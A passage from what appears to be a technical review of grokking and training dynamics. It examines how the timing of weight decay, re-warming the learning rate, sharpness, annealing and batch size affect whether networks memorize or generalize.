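where e_k, u_i and u_j are fixed vectors that represent the key and the permutations. The first term has a separate matrix M_ij for every pair, so it works as a lookup table. The second uses the same two matrices, W₁ and W₂, for all pairs, and stands for the general solution.

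The lookup table learns at a rate that does not depend on γ, the scale of the starting weights. The shared part multiplies its two matrices, so the gradient for each is proportional to the size of the other. Both start small, so the shared part initially learns at a rate proportional to γ². With Ali's constants, it learns γ²/64 times as fast as the table, or 1/100 as fast at γ = 0.8, the value in the main experiments.

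Decay is supposed to work between these two timescales. Before the table has formed, decay shrinks both parts in proportion, so neither gains an advantage. Once the table fits the training data, decay weakens it, some training error returns, and the shared part can learn to correct that error. If decay comes too late, the table has left the shared part almost nothing to learn from, and the network stays with the memorized solution.

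This resembles circuit efficiency, and the results support one of its predictions, that the general solution is harder to reach from small starting weights. With a well-placed window, all 12 seeds passed 0.5 accuracy on unseen pairs at γ = 1.1, but only 8 of 12 did at γ = 0.5.

The theory fits the timing less well. According to Ali, the window opens at 200 to 500 steps and closes at 12,000 to 15,000. But because the rates differ by a factor of 100, the theory implies that the window should close 100 times later than it opens, between 20,000 and 50,000 steps, which is at or after the end of the run. If so, the weaker result for the last window needs another explanation, such as too little time for the network to finish learning.

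The theorem that early decay has no effect also applies only to windows that end before the critical window opens, which happens within the first few hundred steps. It doesn't cover a window from step 0 to step 5,000, and the theory predicts that decay helps during most of that window.

A more basic problem is that the shared part of the model can't solve the task. The expression in brackets is a single number, so for a given key the output always lies along W₁e_k, and the permutations change only its length and sign. The model could therefore give at most two different answers for each key, whereas random permutations can send a key to any of 16. The theory may still be partly right about fast and slow learning, but it does not derive the behaviour of a network that composes permutations.

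### Modular addition and SCAN

Ali reports two tasks on which the window did not appear. On addition modulo 67, networks with constant weight decay generalized at about step 700, while networks with decay only between 10% and 60% of the way through training generalized at about step 3,500. Both groups reached nearly perfect test accuracy, so restricting decay to that period delayed generalization but did not prevent it.

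Ali infers that grokking needs sustained decay. But Ali tried only this window. If the runs had the usual length of at least 15,000 steps, the window began at step 1,500 or later, after the constant-decay networks had generalized. The late start alone may explain the delay.

The other task was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In training, "jump" appears only by itself, and the test combines it with other words. No network translated a single test command completely, with or without decay. The share of correct individual actions was 0.49 without decay and 0.55 to 0.57 with it, whatever the timing. Since no schedule led to the general solution, the experiment couldn't show whether timing helps a network find it.

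Ali suggests that timing matters only where a network can reach both solutions. This explanation fits SCAN but not modular addition. Ali argues that only one solution is accessible in modular addition, but networks trained on that task routinely memorize first and generalize later, so they can clearly reach both.

### Why the sensitive periods differ

Results differ on when weight decay matters. It helps image classifiers and language models most when applied early. On permutation tasks, it seems to fail if it is strong in the first few hundred steps, and in modular addition it can start late and still work. Some of this difference comes from the learning rate schedules. Late decay was weak in the image experiments because the learning rate had fallen, whereas decay applied late in a run with a constant learning rate keeps its full strength.

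Weight decay may also work differently across tasks. In the image classifiers and language models, it mainly keeps the weights small enough for later updates to have a large effect, so starting it early helps for longer. On the small algorithmic tasks, it seems to work largely by weakening a memorized solution, which it cannot do until the network has one. If so, the sensitive period depends on how quickly the network memorizes, and would not fall at the same fraction of training for every task.

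In grokking, the delay before a network generalizes grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so the total amount of decay seems to matter more than when it is applied. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong and colleagues found a similar pattern on addition modulo 97, using ten seeds for each value of λ. The networks generalized after an average of 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1 and 2,100 steps at λ = 1. Only three of ten networks generalized at λ = 2, and none did at λ = 5, so too much decay can prevent generalization on this task.

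The plateau may still be a sensitive period for the form of the solution. On addition modulo 31, Sager and colleagues found that the computation concentrates in a smaller set of neurons during the plateau, while the general rule is forming, rather than later. This agrees with the pulse experiments, where mainly the early pulses sent networks to different regions of weight space.

Turning weight decay off partway through training can matter as much as turning it on. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) tested this on the task of recovering a hidden sparse matrix from measurements of it. Training with no decay or with constant decay fit the measurements but did not recover the matrix accurately. Training with decay for 2,500 steps and none afterward fit the measurements and recovered the matrix accurately. Constant decay helps training find roughly the right solution, but it then keeps pulling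 the weights away from the true values.

### Causes and present contents

Ali's comparison shows that weight decay between steps 5,000 and 10,000 can cause a network to reach the general solution. Decay throughout training gave almost the same accuracy, so this schedule is not the only one that works, and we can't infer a finished network's schedule from its accuracy.

The experiment also does not show whether the network that received weight decay only after step 15,000 had already learned part of the general rule by that step. Finding out would require a direct test of the saved network, such as ablation.

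Ali tried to predict the outcome from the weights a fifth of the way through training, using a measure of how evenly certain matrices in the attention layers spread their effect over different directions. In 40 runs with five strengths of weight decay, the networks that generalized best had middling values of this measure, and those with high or low values mostly failed. But the average value fell steadily as decay got stronger, from 42 without decay to 22 at λ = 0.01, so the measure may reflect little more than the strength of the decay, which the experimenter already knew.

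In the image classifiers, the timing of weight decay affected how well the networks generalized, but it did not determine whether they reached a memorized or a general solution. A network with 7% test error and one with 5% have both learned rules that work on most new photographs.

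## Can raising the learning rate turn memorization into generalization?

Weight decay weakens a memorized solution gradually. A higher learning rate might act more abruptly, by making the solution unstable so that training leaves it within a few steps. If memorized solutions become unstable at lower learning rates than general ones, raising the rate would move a network out of a memorized solution but not out of a general one. The network's response would then help to show which kind of solution it has. **Re-warming** means raising the learning rate again after cutting it, or after a period at a low rate.

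### The stability limit and the catapult effect

In a one-dimensional bowl with curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, so training is stable only if the learning rate η is below 2/a. If a = 50, the limit is 0.04. With η = 0.03, the weight overshoots but halves its distance from the minimum at every step. With η = 0.05, the distance grows by half at every step, or about 58-fold in ten steps. When there are many weights, the direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first as η rises.

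With a fixed curvature, the weight would keep moving away. In a neural network the curvature changes as the weights move, and Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed that this can let training recover. Their simplest model has two lists of n weights, u and v, and outputs f = (u·v)/√n. It has one training example, with target 0, so the loss is f²/2. The curvature is a = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, and each step of gradient descent gives exactly

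f ← (1 − ηa + η²f²/n) f

a ← a + (ηf²/n)(ηa − 4)

If η is between 2/a and 4/a, the output at first grows at every step. In the second equation, the curvature falls faster as the output gets larger. Once the curvature is below 2/η, the output shrinks and training converges at a flatter point. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult effect.

One example has n = 1,000, a starting curvature of a = 50, a starting output of 16.7 and a learning rate of 0.06. Under these equations, the loss grows about 670-fold in six steps and then collapses, and the curvature settles at about 4. At learning rates above 4/a (0.08 here), the loss grows without limit. Networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, could still be trained at rates up to about 12/a.

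If a memorized solution has a sharpness of 50 and a general one has a sharpness of 10, their learning rate limits are 0.04 and 0.2, so a rate of 0.06 would dislodge only the memorized solution. This reasoning assumes that memorized solutions are sharper and that the flatter solution the network reaches is general. The catapult effect could just as well carry the network to a flatter memorized solution.

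Lewkowycz and colleagues didn't test either assumption, because they used high learning rates from the start of training rather than raising the rate after a network had memorized its data. They also used squared error and SGD, whereas most grokking experiments use cross-entropy and a version of Adam. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found that a catapult effect also occurs with two-class cross-entropy, but the effect depends on whether a straight boundary can separate the classes, and the theory covers only networks without nonlinear units.

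### Are memorized solutions sharper?

Xu's experiment on nested parentheses seems to support the first assumption. Xu measured curvature along the directions in which the attention weights had recently moved most. In the generalizing network, curvature was about 0.08 along the leading direction, and the other measured directions were also flat. In the memorizing network, curvature reached 1.84 along one of the non-leading directions.

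Xu measured curvature only in directions taken from five consecutive updates, and only for the weights in the attention layers. Either network could have had a much sharper direction elsewhere, so these values may be well below its sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction.

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, estimated the largest curvature over all the weights and found the opposite. Harwani trained small transformers on 30% of the possible additions modulo 97 or 113. Nearly all the networks trained with weight decay generalized, and none of those trained without it did. The table gives the average sharpness at the end of training.

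| Network | Sharpness without weight decay | Sharpness with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, modulus 113 | 0.0021 | 0.055 |
| One layer, modulus 97 | 0.0017 | 0.16 |
| Two layers, modulus 113 | 7.0 | 59,000 |
| Two layers, modulus 97 | 4.1 | 23,000 |

Under plain gradient descent, the one-layer memorizing network for modulus 113 would stay stable up to a learning rate of about 940, but the generalizing network only up to about 37. Raising the learning rate would therefore destabilize the generalizing network first.

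The individual values are rough, since each average covers three runs and the standard deviation is often as large as the average. The two-layer networks with weight decay had also fallen to 82 to 88% accuracy on new pairs by the end, so their very high sharpness may come from a period of instability. On another measure, which combines the size of the last layer with the network's confidence, the one-layer memorizing networks were sharper (48 against 9 for modulus 113).

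Confidence probably explains part of the result. With cross-entropy and two possible answers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the right answer. This falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A network trained without weight decay can keep increasing its logits, which makes the training loss very flat without changing its answers. A fair comparison would compare the two networks at the same training loss.

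The limit on the learning rate also depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each step by √v, where v is the running average of the squared gradient, so the limit for a single weight is 2√v/a, leaving momentum aside. As an example with invented values of √v, if √v is 0.000001 in a very confident memorizing network with curvature 0.002, and 0.0001 in a generalizing one with curvature 0.055, the limits are 0.001 and 0.0036. The memorizing network is then less stable, even though its curvature is lower. We therefore can't tell from Xu's or Harwani's measurements which solution a higher rate would dislodge under Adam.

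### Why memorization can look flat

The loss on a single memorized example is often sharp, because a small change to the weights can destroy the stored answer. But training usually follows the average loss over many examples. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that different examples are sharp in different directions, so averaging makes memorization look flat. If each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 50 in its own direction, where the other examples are flat, the average loss has a curvature of only 0.05 in each of those directions. If every example has a curvature of 1 in the same direction, the average loss also has a curvature of 1 in that direction.

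They tested this by removing the low-curvature (flat) parts of some weight matrices. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the share of memorized training passages the model reproduced exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, it reduced the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 82% to 3.5% and raised accuracy on new images from 67% to 72%. This is good evidence that much of the memorization used flat directions. The edit also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, so flat directions are used for more than verbatim copies.

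A small model from Harwani's paper shows the same effect. The inputs are d values of +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one neuron for each training example, while the generalizing network has one for each combination of the first few inputs. Harwani proved that the curvature summed over all directions is equal for the two networks when their weights have the same scale, and concluded that flatness cannot distinguish them.

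The largest curvature differs between the two networks, though. With 20 inputs, 1,000 examples, a weight scale of 1 and four neurons in the general network, it is 0.022 for the memorizing network and about 1 for the general one, because about 250 examples share each general neuron. Gradient descent is therefore stable up to a learning rate of about 91 for the memorizing network and about 2 for the general one. In this model too, a rising learning rate would dislodge the general solution long before the memorized one.

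### Sharpness, scale and training history

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this for networks with ReLU units. Dividing the weights into a layer by ten and multiplying the weights out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged, but raises the curvature along the incoming weights 100-fold. A curvature of 0.08, as in Xu's generalizing network, would become 8. The rescaled network would be unstable at lower learning rates than the original, so it would respond differently to re-warming despite having learned the same function.

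*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even sharpness measures that correct for scale were poor indicators of generalization across all the models it compared. They worked in some narrow settings, such as one type of image classifier with a particular kind of data augmentation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) defends the general link, arguing that flatter solutions are easier to compress and tend to leave wider margins between classes. These are reasons to expect that flatter solutions tend to generalize better, but they are not enough to tell whether a particular network has memorized or generalized.

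Sharpness also depends on how a network was trained. Full-batch gradient descent tends to raise sharpness to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the noise in small batches usually keeps it lower. Two networks trained with different learning rates or batch sizes could therefore respond differently to the same increase in learning rate, even if they have learned the same thing.

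*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a more promising sign of memorization in image generators. When a model starts to memorize, curvature on the training data begins to differ from curvature on held-out data. But this curvature is with respect to the input image, so it does not set the stability limit for the weights. The comparison also requires held-out data and could not show how many copies of a particular image the training set contained.

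### Does seeking flatness cause generalization?

Harwani also used sharpness-aware minimization to test whether a flat solution is enough to produce generalization. At each step, this training method finds nearby weights where the loss is about as high as possible, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Without weight decay, it usually produced the flattest networks in the experiment, but none of the 180 runs generalized. Moving a network to a flatter region, as the catapult effect does, therefore does not guarantee that it will generalize.

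The method sped up generalization when combined with weight decay. In the one-layer networks for modulus 97, it cut the average time from about 11,200 epochs to 2,800, but each step needs two gradients, so computation fell by only about half. The networks trained with both also ended up sharper than those trained with weight decay alone (0.73 against 0.16).

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes an experiment by Han and colleagues in which preventing networks from becoming flatter hindered their escape from memorization. The two findings are compatible if flatness helps a network leave a memorizing solution but something else, such as weight decay, determines which solution it reaches next.

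### Re-warming during grokking

The most direct evidence on re-warming comes from Lyle and colleagues, who trained small transformers on addition modulo 117 for up to a million steps. The training set was 20% of the addition table, or about 2,740 of the 13,689 pairs, and the networks usually fit it within 1,000 steps. A test accuracy of 20% is not evidence that a network has learned the general rule, because about 20% of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse, and a network could answer those by learning only that order doesn't matter.

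The re-warming test began with networks trained at a learning rate too low for generalization. After delays of different lengths, the rate was raised over 1,000 steps and then gradually lowered. The networks generalized soon after the increase when the rate peaked at 0.01, even if the increase came after several hundred thousand steps, but not when it peaked at 0.001. Because generalization followed the increase to 0.01 regardless of when the increase came, it is unlikely that these networks were about to generalize anyway. They could also still reach the general solution after a long period of memorization.

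Lyle and colleagues explain the result by how much the network's internal signals change. They used two measures, each comparing a hidden layer at two points in training:

- The feature covariance records how similar the layer's signals are for each pair of training examples, after adjusting for their overall size.
- The activation pattern records which neurons are on for each example.

Raising the learning rate to 0.01 changed these measures considerably, while raising it to 0.001 did not. A network can learn new output-layer weights without changing either measure much, and this may be enough to memorize, but to generalize it has to change its features.

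Large changes are not enough, however, because a network can move from one memorized solution to another. Lyle and colleagues held the norms of the weight matrices roughly constant and found that networks generalized quickly and consistently without LayerNorm. When they added LayerNorm, the networks did not generalize at all, even with a high learning rate.

The experimenters attribute the failure to the attention layer, which scores each position in the input and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. LayerNorm made this layer's inputs much larger. Each score is a product of two signals computed from the inputs, so doubling the inputs quadruples the scores. If two positions have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 73% of the attention. With scores of 4 and 0, it gets 98%, and a small change in score shifts its share only about one-eleventh as much. An ordinary network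 can shrink the weights that produce the scores, but one with constant norms cannot. When the experimenters applied weight decay to LayerNorm's scaling factors, the networks generalized again.

The re-warmed networks had this combination of LayerNorm, constant weight norms and decay on the scaling factors. The constant norms are an advantage because they make a tenfold higher learning rate a tenfold higher effective learning rate. The decay is a possible confound, because it was necessary for generalization in these networks. If it is proportional to the learning rate, as is usual, re-warming to 0.01 made it ten times stronger than re-warming to 0.001 would, and this could account for some of the effect. A branch with the higher learning rate and a tenth of the decay coefficient would control for this.

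The experiment also does not show that the networks left their memorized solutions through a catapult. Lyle and colleagues did not plot training accuracy, so it is unclear whether it fell during re-warming. The networks may instead have moved smoothly, but faster than before, along a surface of solutions that all fit the training data.

### Other evidence on the learning rate

Experiments with a constant learning rate give mixed results. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to results from 384 configurations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic. The time to generalization was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so a rate ten times higher shortened it by a factor of about 3.2. By that formula, the networks that failed to generalize at a learning rate of 0.001 in the re-warming experiment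 might only have needed longer training.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) reports a case where a higher learning rate led to memorization. Two-layer networks trained with Adam on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 127 generalized at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005. In Tian's theory, each hidden neuron climbs towards one of many peaks, each representing a feature it could learn. With little data, some peaks represent features that do not generalize, and larger steps may carry a neuron to one of them.

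These networks trained at a high learning rate from the start, so the result does not contradict the re-warming experiment. The architectures also differ, and a rate of 0.005 may not have the same effect in both. But the two results show that higher rates do not always favour general solutions.

### Effective learning rate or weight norm?

Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate drives grokking, and that a lower weight norm helps because it raises this rate. Truong and colleagues dispute this, citing their clamp experiment, which tested each of four weight norms at four learning rates. Raising the norm 1.53-fold, from 0.85 to 1.30 times its critical value, lengthened the median time to generalization about 19-fold, while an eightfold change in the learning rate changed that time only about twofold.

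Under Adam, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖, so a 1.53-fold higher norm should have the same effect as a 1.53-fold lower learning rate. Even in the row of the table where the learning rate mattered most, a change of that size would lengthen the delay by only about 27%. Networks with the highest norm and a learning rate of 0.008 took 11 times as long to generalize as those with the lowest norm and a learning rate of 0.001, even though their effective learning rate was about five times as high.

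The effective learning rate therefore can't explain the clamp results by itself. These networks have no normalization layers, so the norm also sets the scale of the output. Making all three weight matrices 1.53 times as large multiplies the logits by roughly 3.6. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* attributes the delay to this change in the logits. A higher learning rate doesn't change the scale of the logits, at least at first, so it can't compensate for a high norm.

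The learning rate mattered more when Truong and colleagues let the norm change freely. At a weight decay of 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalization sevenfold, while the norm at generalization stayed within about 1%. This is probably because weight decay acts in proportion to the learning rate, so a higher rate also lowers the norm faster. Clamping the norm prevents this. In ordinary training, much of the learning rate's apparent effect may therefore be an effect of the norm.

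The same problem affects part of the evidence from Lyle and colleagues. In their networks without LayerNorm, periodically restoring the weights to their initial norm led to quick generalization. As they say, this kept the effective learning rate from falling. But it also kept the norm from growing, which Truong and colleagues would expect to speed up generalization for a different reason, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

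The re-warming runs are better evidence for the effective learning rate, because the norms of the weight matrices stayed constant while the learning rate rose. The networks in these runs also used LayerNorm, which makes the output much less sensitive to the size of the weights before it. This fits the weak effect of clamping in Truong and colleagues' transformer with LayerNorm. Most plausibly, both groups are right about different networks. The weight norm can matter far more than the effective learning rate when it sets the scale of the output, but it matters less when normalization removes that link.

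### Comparing memorizing and general networks

To use re-warming as a diagnostic test, we need to know how it affects both networks that have generalized and networks that have not yet done so. Lyle and colleagues re-warmed only the latter, and no one seems to have published a comparison with matched networks that had generalized.

Test accuracy at the end of re-warming would be a poor measure for such a comparison, because a high score would not show which solution the network had before. The networks that had memorized their training pairs reached perfect test accuracy after re-warming to 0.01, and a network that had already learned the rule probably would too.

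The immediate change in training loss would be more useful. An experimenter could save networks shortly before and after generalization, match them on training loss, weight norm and past learning rates, and then raise the learning rate in both while keeping the weight decay per step unchanged. The test would be informative if the loss jumped only in the memorizing networks. However, Harwani's measurements and the model with shared neurons suggest that the loss might jump first in the networks that generalize.

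The experimenter would also have to measure the jump quickly. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can move a typical weight in a network like Truong and colleagues' by as much as its starting size in about six steps. After that, the response may reflect new learning more than the solution the network had before.

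## What do a lower learning rate and a larger batch reveal?

Training runs for image classifiers and language models usually end with **annealing**, which means lowering the learning rate towards zero. Accuracy often jumps when annealing begins. The network may already have had a good solution that gradient noise was obscuring, or it may have started to learn something new, which might be a general rule or a shortcut. Increasing the batch size is a useful comparison because it also reduces gradient noise but doesn't change the learning rate.

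### Two ways to reduce the noise

Under SGD, dividing the learning rate by five and multiplying the batch size by five have nearly the same effect over one pass through the data. The lower rate shortens each step to a fifth of its length, and the larger batch cuts the number of steps to a fifth. Either way, the average gradient moves the weights a fifth as far per pass, and weight decay shrinks them a fifth as much.

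The random part of the movement matches too. Its variance per step is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The lower rate divides this variance by 25 and keeps the number of steps the same. The larger batch divides both the variance per step and the number of steps by five, so the total variance per pass is also 25 times smaller.

Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One schedule cut the learning rate fivefold at each of three points in training. Another kept the rate constant and increased the batch size fivefold at the same points. A third increased the batch size at the first point and cut the learning rate at the other two. The three training-loss curves were almost identical when plotted against passes through the data, as were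 the three test-accuracy curves. The classifier's normalization layers used groups of 128 images regardless of batch size, because a larger batch would otherwise have changed the network's signals as well as the noise.

A second experiment tried to reduce the number of updates further by starting with larger steps and larger batches.

| Schedule | Updates | Test accuracy | Median of five more runs |
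|---|---|---|---|
| Falling learning rate | about 80,000 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Growing batch | about 29,000 | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Growing batch, starting rate and batch five times as high | under 6,500 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| The same with more momentum | under 2,500 | 93.3% | 93.5% |

Momentum makes each step follow a running total of recent gradients. In the last schedule, an old gradient takes about three passes through the data to fade from this total, compared with about a fortieth of a pass in the first. The total therefore adapts too slowly when the noise changes. The equivalence also holds only when batches are much smaller than the training set, so Smith and colleagues stopped increasing the batch size at 5,120 of the 50,000 images and lowered the learning rate from there.

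Cutting the learning rate fivefold also raises the sharpness limit for stable training, 2/η, fivefold, while enlarging the batch does not change it. If lowering the rate affects the network but a matching increase in batch size does not, the length of the steps may matter more than the noise.

With Adam, a lower rate and a larger batch differ in another way. The square-root rule of Malladi and colleagues equates a fivefold lower rate with a 25-fold larger batch when noise dominates the gradient. If the batch grows only fivefold, the consistent part of the movement per pass through the data is about 2.2 times as large as with the lower rate, and the random part has five times the variance. A 25-fold larger batch makes both match the lower-rate run, but AdamW then applies only a fifth as much weight decay per pass, so the experimenter also has to raise the weight decay coefficient λ fivefold.

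Smith and colleagues nevertheless used factors of five with Adam, and the test-accuracy curves stayed close together. Noise may not have dominated the gradient in those runs, or test accuracy on this task may be too insensitive to show the mismatch.

### Why a low rate might favour a shortcut

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2020) argues that the learning rate affects the order in which a network learns different patterns, and that this order affects the final solution. Its theory uses two kinds of pattern. The first is noisy but simple. A straight boundary separates its two classes, though locating that boundary takes many examples. The second is compact, with only three possible directions, so a few examples are enough to learn it. But no straight boundary can separate its classes, because the middle direction has one label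 and its two neighbours have the other.

Suppose 20% of the training examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% contain only the compact one and 60% contain both. The compact pattern needs a precise arrangement of active neurons, but at a high learning rate, noise keeps changing which neurons are on. The network therefore learns the noisy pattern first, using all 80% of the examples that contain it. After the learning rate is lowered, the set of active neurons stabilizes, and the network learns the compact pattern from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern, while keeping what it learned about the noisy one.

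A network trained with a low learning rate from the start learns the compact pattern almost at once. It then answers correctly on every example that contains both patterns, so those examples change it little. With the loss Li and colleagues use, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the right answer. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient becomes 50 times smaller. The network therefore has to learn the noisy pattern mainly from the 20% of examples where it appears alone.

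Li and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer network with artificial noise added to each update. The number of examples with only the noisy pattern is about half the number of dimensions in the pattern, which is too few to locate the boundary, so the low-rate network gets a constant fraction of such examples wrong. The network that starts at a high rate and anneals has an error smaller by a factor of roughly √(d/N), ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of training examples.

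### The patch experiment

Li and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by putting a 7 × 7 pixel patch in the centre of some CIFAR-10 images. The patch was a fixed random pattern with a small variation that depended on the image's class. About 20% of training updates used photographs without patches, 16% used patches alone, and 64% used photographs with patches.

Three classifiers each trained for 60 epochs. The first had a learning rate of 0.1, which fell to 0.004 at epoch 30. The other two had a rate of 0.004 throughout, but the third also had random noise added to its internal signals until about epoch 30. The second classifier very quickly learned to recognize images containing only a patch, while the first and third learned this only after the rate or the noise had fallen.

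| Training | Accuracy with patches | Accuracy without patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rate, then annealing | 95.35% | 87.61% | 7.7 points |
| Low rate throughout | 92.83% | 69.89% | 22.9 points |
| Low rate with added noise | 94.43% | 81.36% | 13.1 points |

The low-rate classifier relied heavily on the patch, losing 23 points without it. It had also learned surprisingly little from the patched photographs. When Li and colleagues trained a low-rate classifier on ordinary photographs, it reached 83% with all 50,000 and 65% with only 10,000, the number that never had a patch in the main experiment. The 70% in the table is much closer to 65%. The annealed classifier reached 90% with all 50,000 ordinary photographs and 76% with 10,000, so its 88% in the main experiment suggests that it had learned from most of the photographs.

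When tested without patches, the annealed classifier scores 18 points higher than the low-rate one, but the controls show that it would have scored 7 points higher even if there had been no patches in training. Adding patches to the training data lowered the low-rate classifier's score by about 13 points and the annealed classifier's by about 2. Noise seems to explain much of this, because adding it to the low-rate classifier recovered 11 points.

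Li and colleagues exposed the shortcut by removing the patch, though, not by changing the learning rate. They could do this because they had designed the patch and had test images without it. They had also tuned its strength so that networks trained at the two learning rates would use it differently. Someone without this knowledge would have seen accuracies of 95% and 93%, and a jump when the rate fell. The jump would not have revealed the shortcut, because accuracy also jumps after annealing when the same kind of classifier is trained on ordinary photographs.

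Li and colleagues call the patch memorizable, but the low-rate classifier scored 93% on new images that had one. It had learned a rule that works as long as the patch is present, which is not memorization in the sense used here. The experiment therefore shows that the learning rate can influence which of two rules a network relies on. It compared whole runs, whereas a branching version would split the high-rate run at epoch 30, anneal the learning rate in only one branch, and test both branches on patches alone.

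### Annealing as a measurement

Lowering the learning rate can reveal progress that a high rate hides. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) kept training image classifiers at their high initial rate after validation accuracy had levelled off. The extra training brought no apparent benefit at first, but the classifiers ended with substantially better accuracy once the rate was lowered. Their weights had evidently been changing in useful ways while accuracy stayed flat, as they do on a grokking plateau.

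An experimenter could anneal a short branch from each of several checkpoints and compare the results. But as the patch experiment shows, a network may learn something new during annealing, so the annealed accuracy shows what a checkpoint can quickly become with further training. On a grokking plateau, a lower learning rate would probably just delay generalization, because it shortens the steps and usually weakens the weight decay.

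The effect of lowering the learning rate also depends on whether the network had already converged. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier at many constant learning rates, then continued each run at several lower ones. They held the weight norm fixed and made the network's output independent of it, so a constant learning rate was also a constant effective learning rate.

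At low initial learning rates, the classifier converged, and lowering the rate further made no noticeable difference. At rates slightly too high for convergence, the loss hovered above its minimum. Lowering the rate from there gave the best test accuracy, whatever the lower rate, and there was almost no barrier between the resulting networks. When the initial rate was higher still, the final accuracy was worse and depended on the lower rate, and training-error barriers appeared between the networks.

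A large improvement after annealing suggests that the network had not yet settled. If annealing brings no improvement, that is little evidence of how well the network generalizes, because networks that had converged at different low learning rates all failed to improve even though their test accuracies were quite different.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also examined which features the networks used. They built a task with 16 features, each enough to determine the label, and tested the networks on inputs where only one feature was informative. Networks trained at a low rate did about equally well on all 16, but not very well on any. Networks trained at rates just above the convergence limit relied on a few features, did much better on those, and still relied on them after the rate fell. On photographs, the best initial rates led classifiers to rely mostly on detail of intermediate size and less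 on background colour or very coarse shapes.

Like Li and colleagues, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that starting with a low learning rate tends to give worse generalization. But they point out that earlier researchers expected high rates to favour patterns that are easy to fit, whereas their own classifiers favoured more complex features when these were more useful. They also warn that a feature can be useful on the training data but misleading elsewhere. A network that relies on a few features may therefore rely on the wrong ones.

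### Switching to a larger batch

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on batch size in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10% of the training set. Both sizes usually gave nearly perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with the larger batches. One CIFAR-10 classifier scored 80.0% with small batches and 77.3% with large ones.

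Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to sharpness. They measured how far the loss could rise within a small box around the final weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss at those weights. For that classifier, the rise was about 29% with small batches and 707% with large ones. They argue that the noise from small batches pushes a network out of sharp regions, while a network trained with large batches stays in whichever region it reaches first.

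"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" (Keskar et al., 2017) tested the effect of switching from small to large batches partway through training. A network was trained with small batches for 100 epochs and saved after each one, and training then continued from every checkpoint with large batches for another 100 epochs. Branches that started after only a few epochs generalized no better than a network trained with large batches from the start, and they also ended in sharp minima. Branches that started later generalized better. We would expect this if the noise from small batches matters most early in training, but the later branches also started from networks that already generalized well, so they may only have preserved that ability.

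The branches also made very few updates. On CIFAR-10, a batch with 10% of the data means 10 updates per epoch, or 1,000 in 100 epochs, compared with nearly 20,000 for the small batches. Hoffer and colleagues argue that this shortage of updates causes the gap. In their experiments, the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates at every batch size. Raising the learning rate and computing normalization statistics over small groups of examples reduced one gap from 5% to between 1% and 2%. The gap disappeared when they also trained the large-batch networks for as many updates as the small-batch ones.

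Keskar and colleagues trained their main networks until the loss stopped improving, so extra updates at the end would probably not have helped. Hoffer and colleagues added updates during the high-learning-rate phase, which they consider the important one. Their result shows that large batches do not have to generalize worse, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of updates, because they also changed the learning rate and normalization.

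The sharpness measurements also have the scale problem that Dinh and colleagues identified. Keskar and colleagues' box has a width for each weight proportional to the weight's magnitude plus one. Most weights in such networks have magnitudes far below one, so the box barely adjusts to their scale. Even if the measurements are right, they compare networks that all generalize to some degree.

A network can also leave a memorized solution without noise from small batches. Nanda and colleagues' network did so when trained on full batches. Smaller batches might still change how long this takes.

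### Larger batches in language models

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) used proper branches to find the critical batch size of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The critical batch size is the largest batch that does not slow learning per token of text (a token is a word or part of a word). From each of a series of checkpoints, they started branches with different batch sizes, multiplied the learning rate by √k when the batch was k times as large, and trained for 2 billion tokens. They then picked the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller one.

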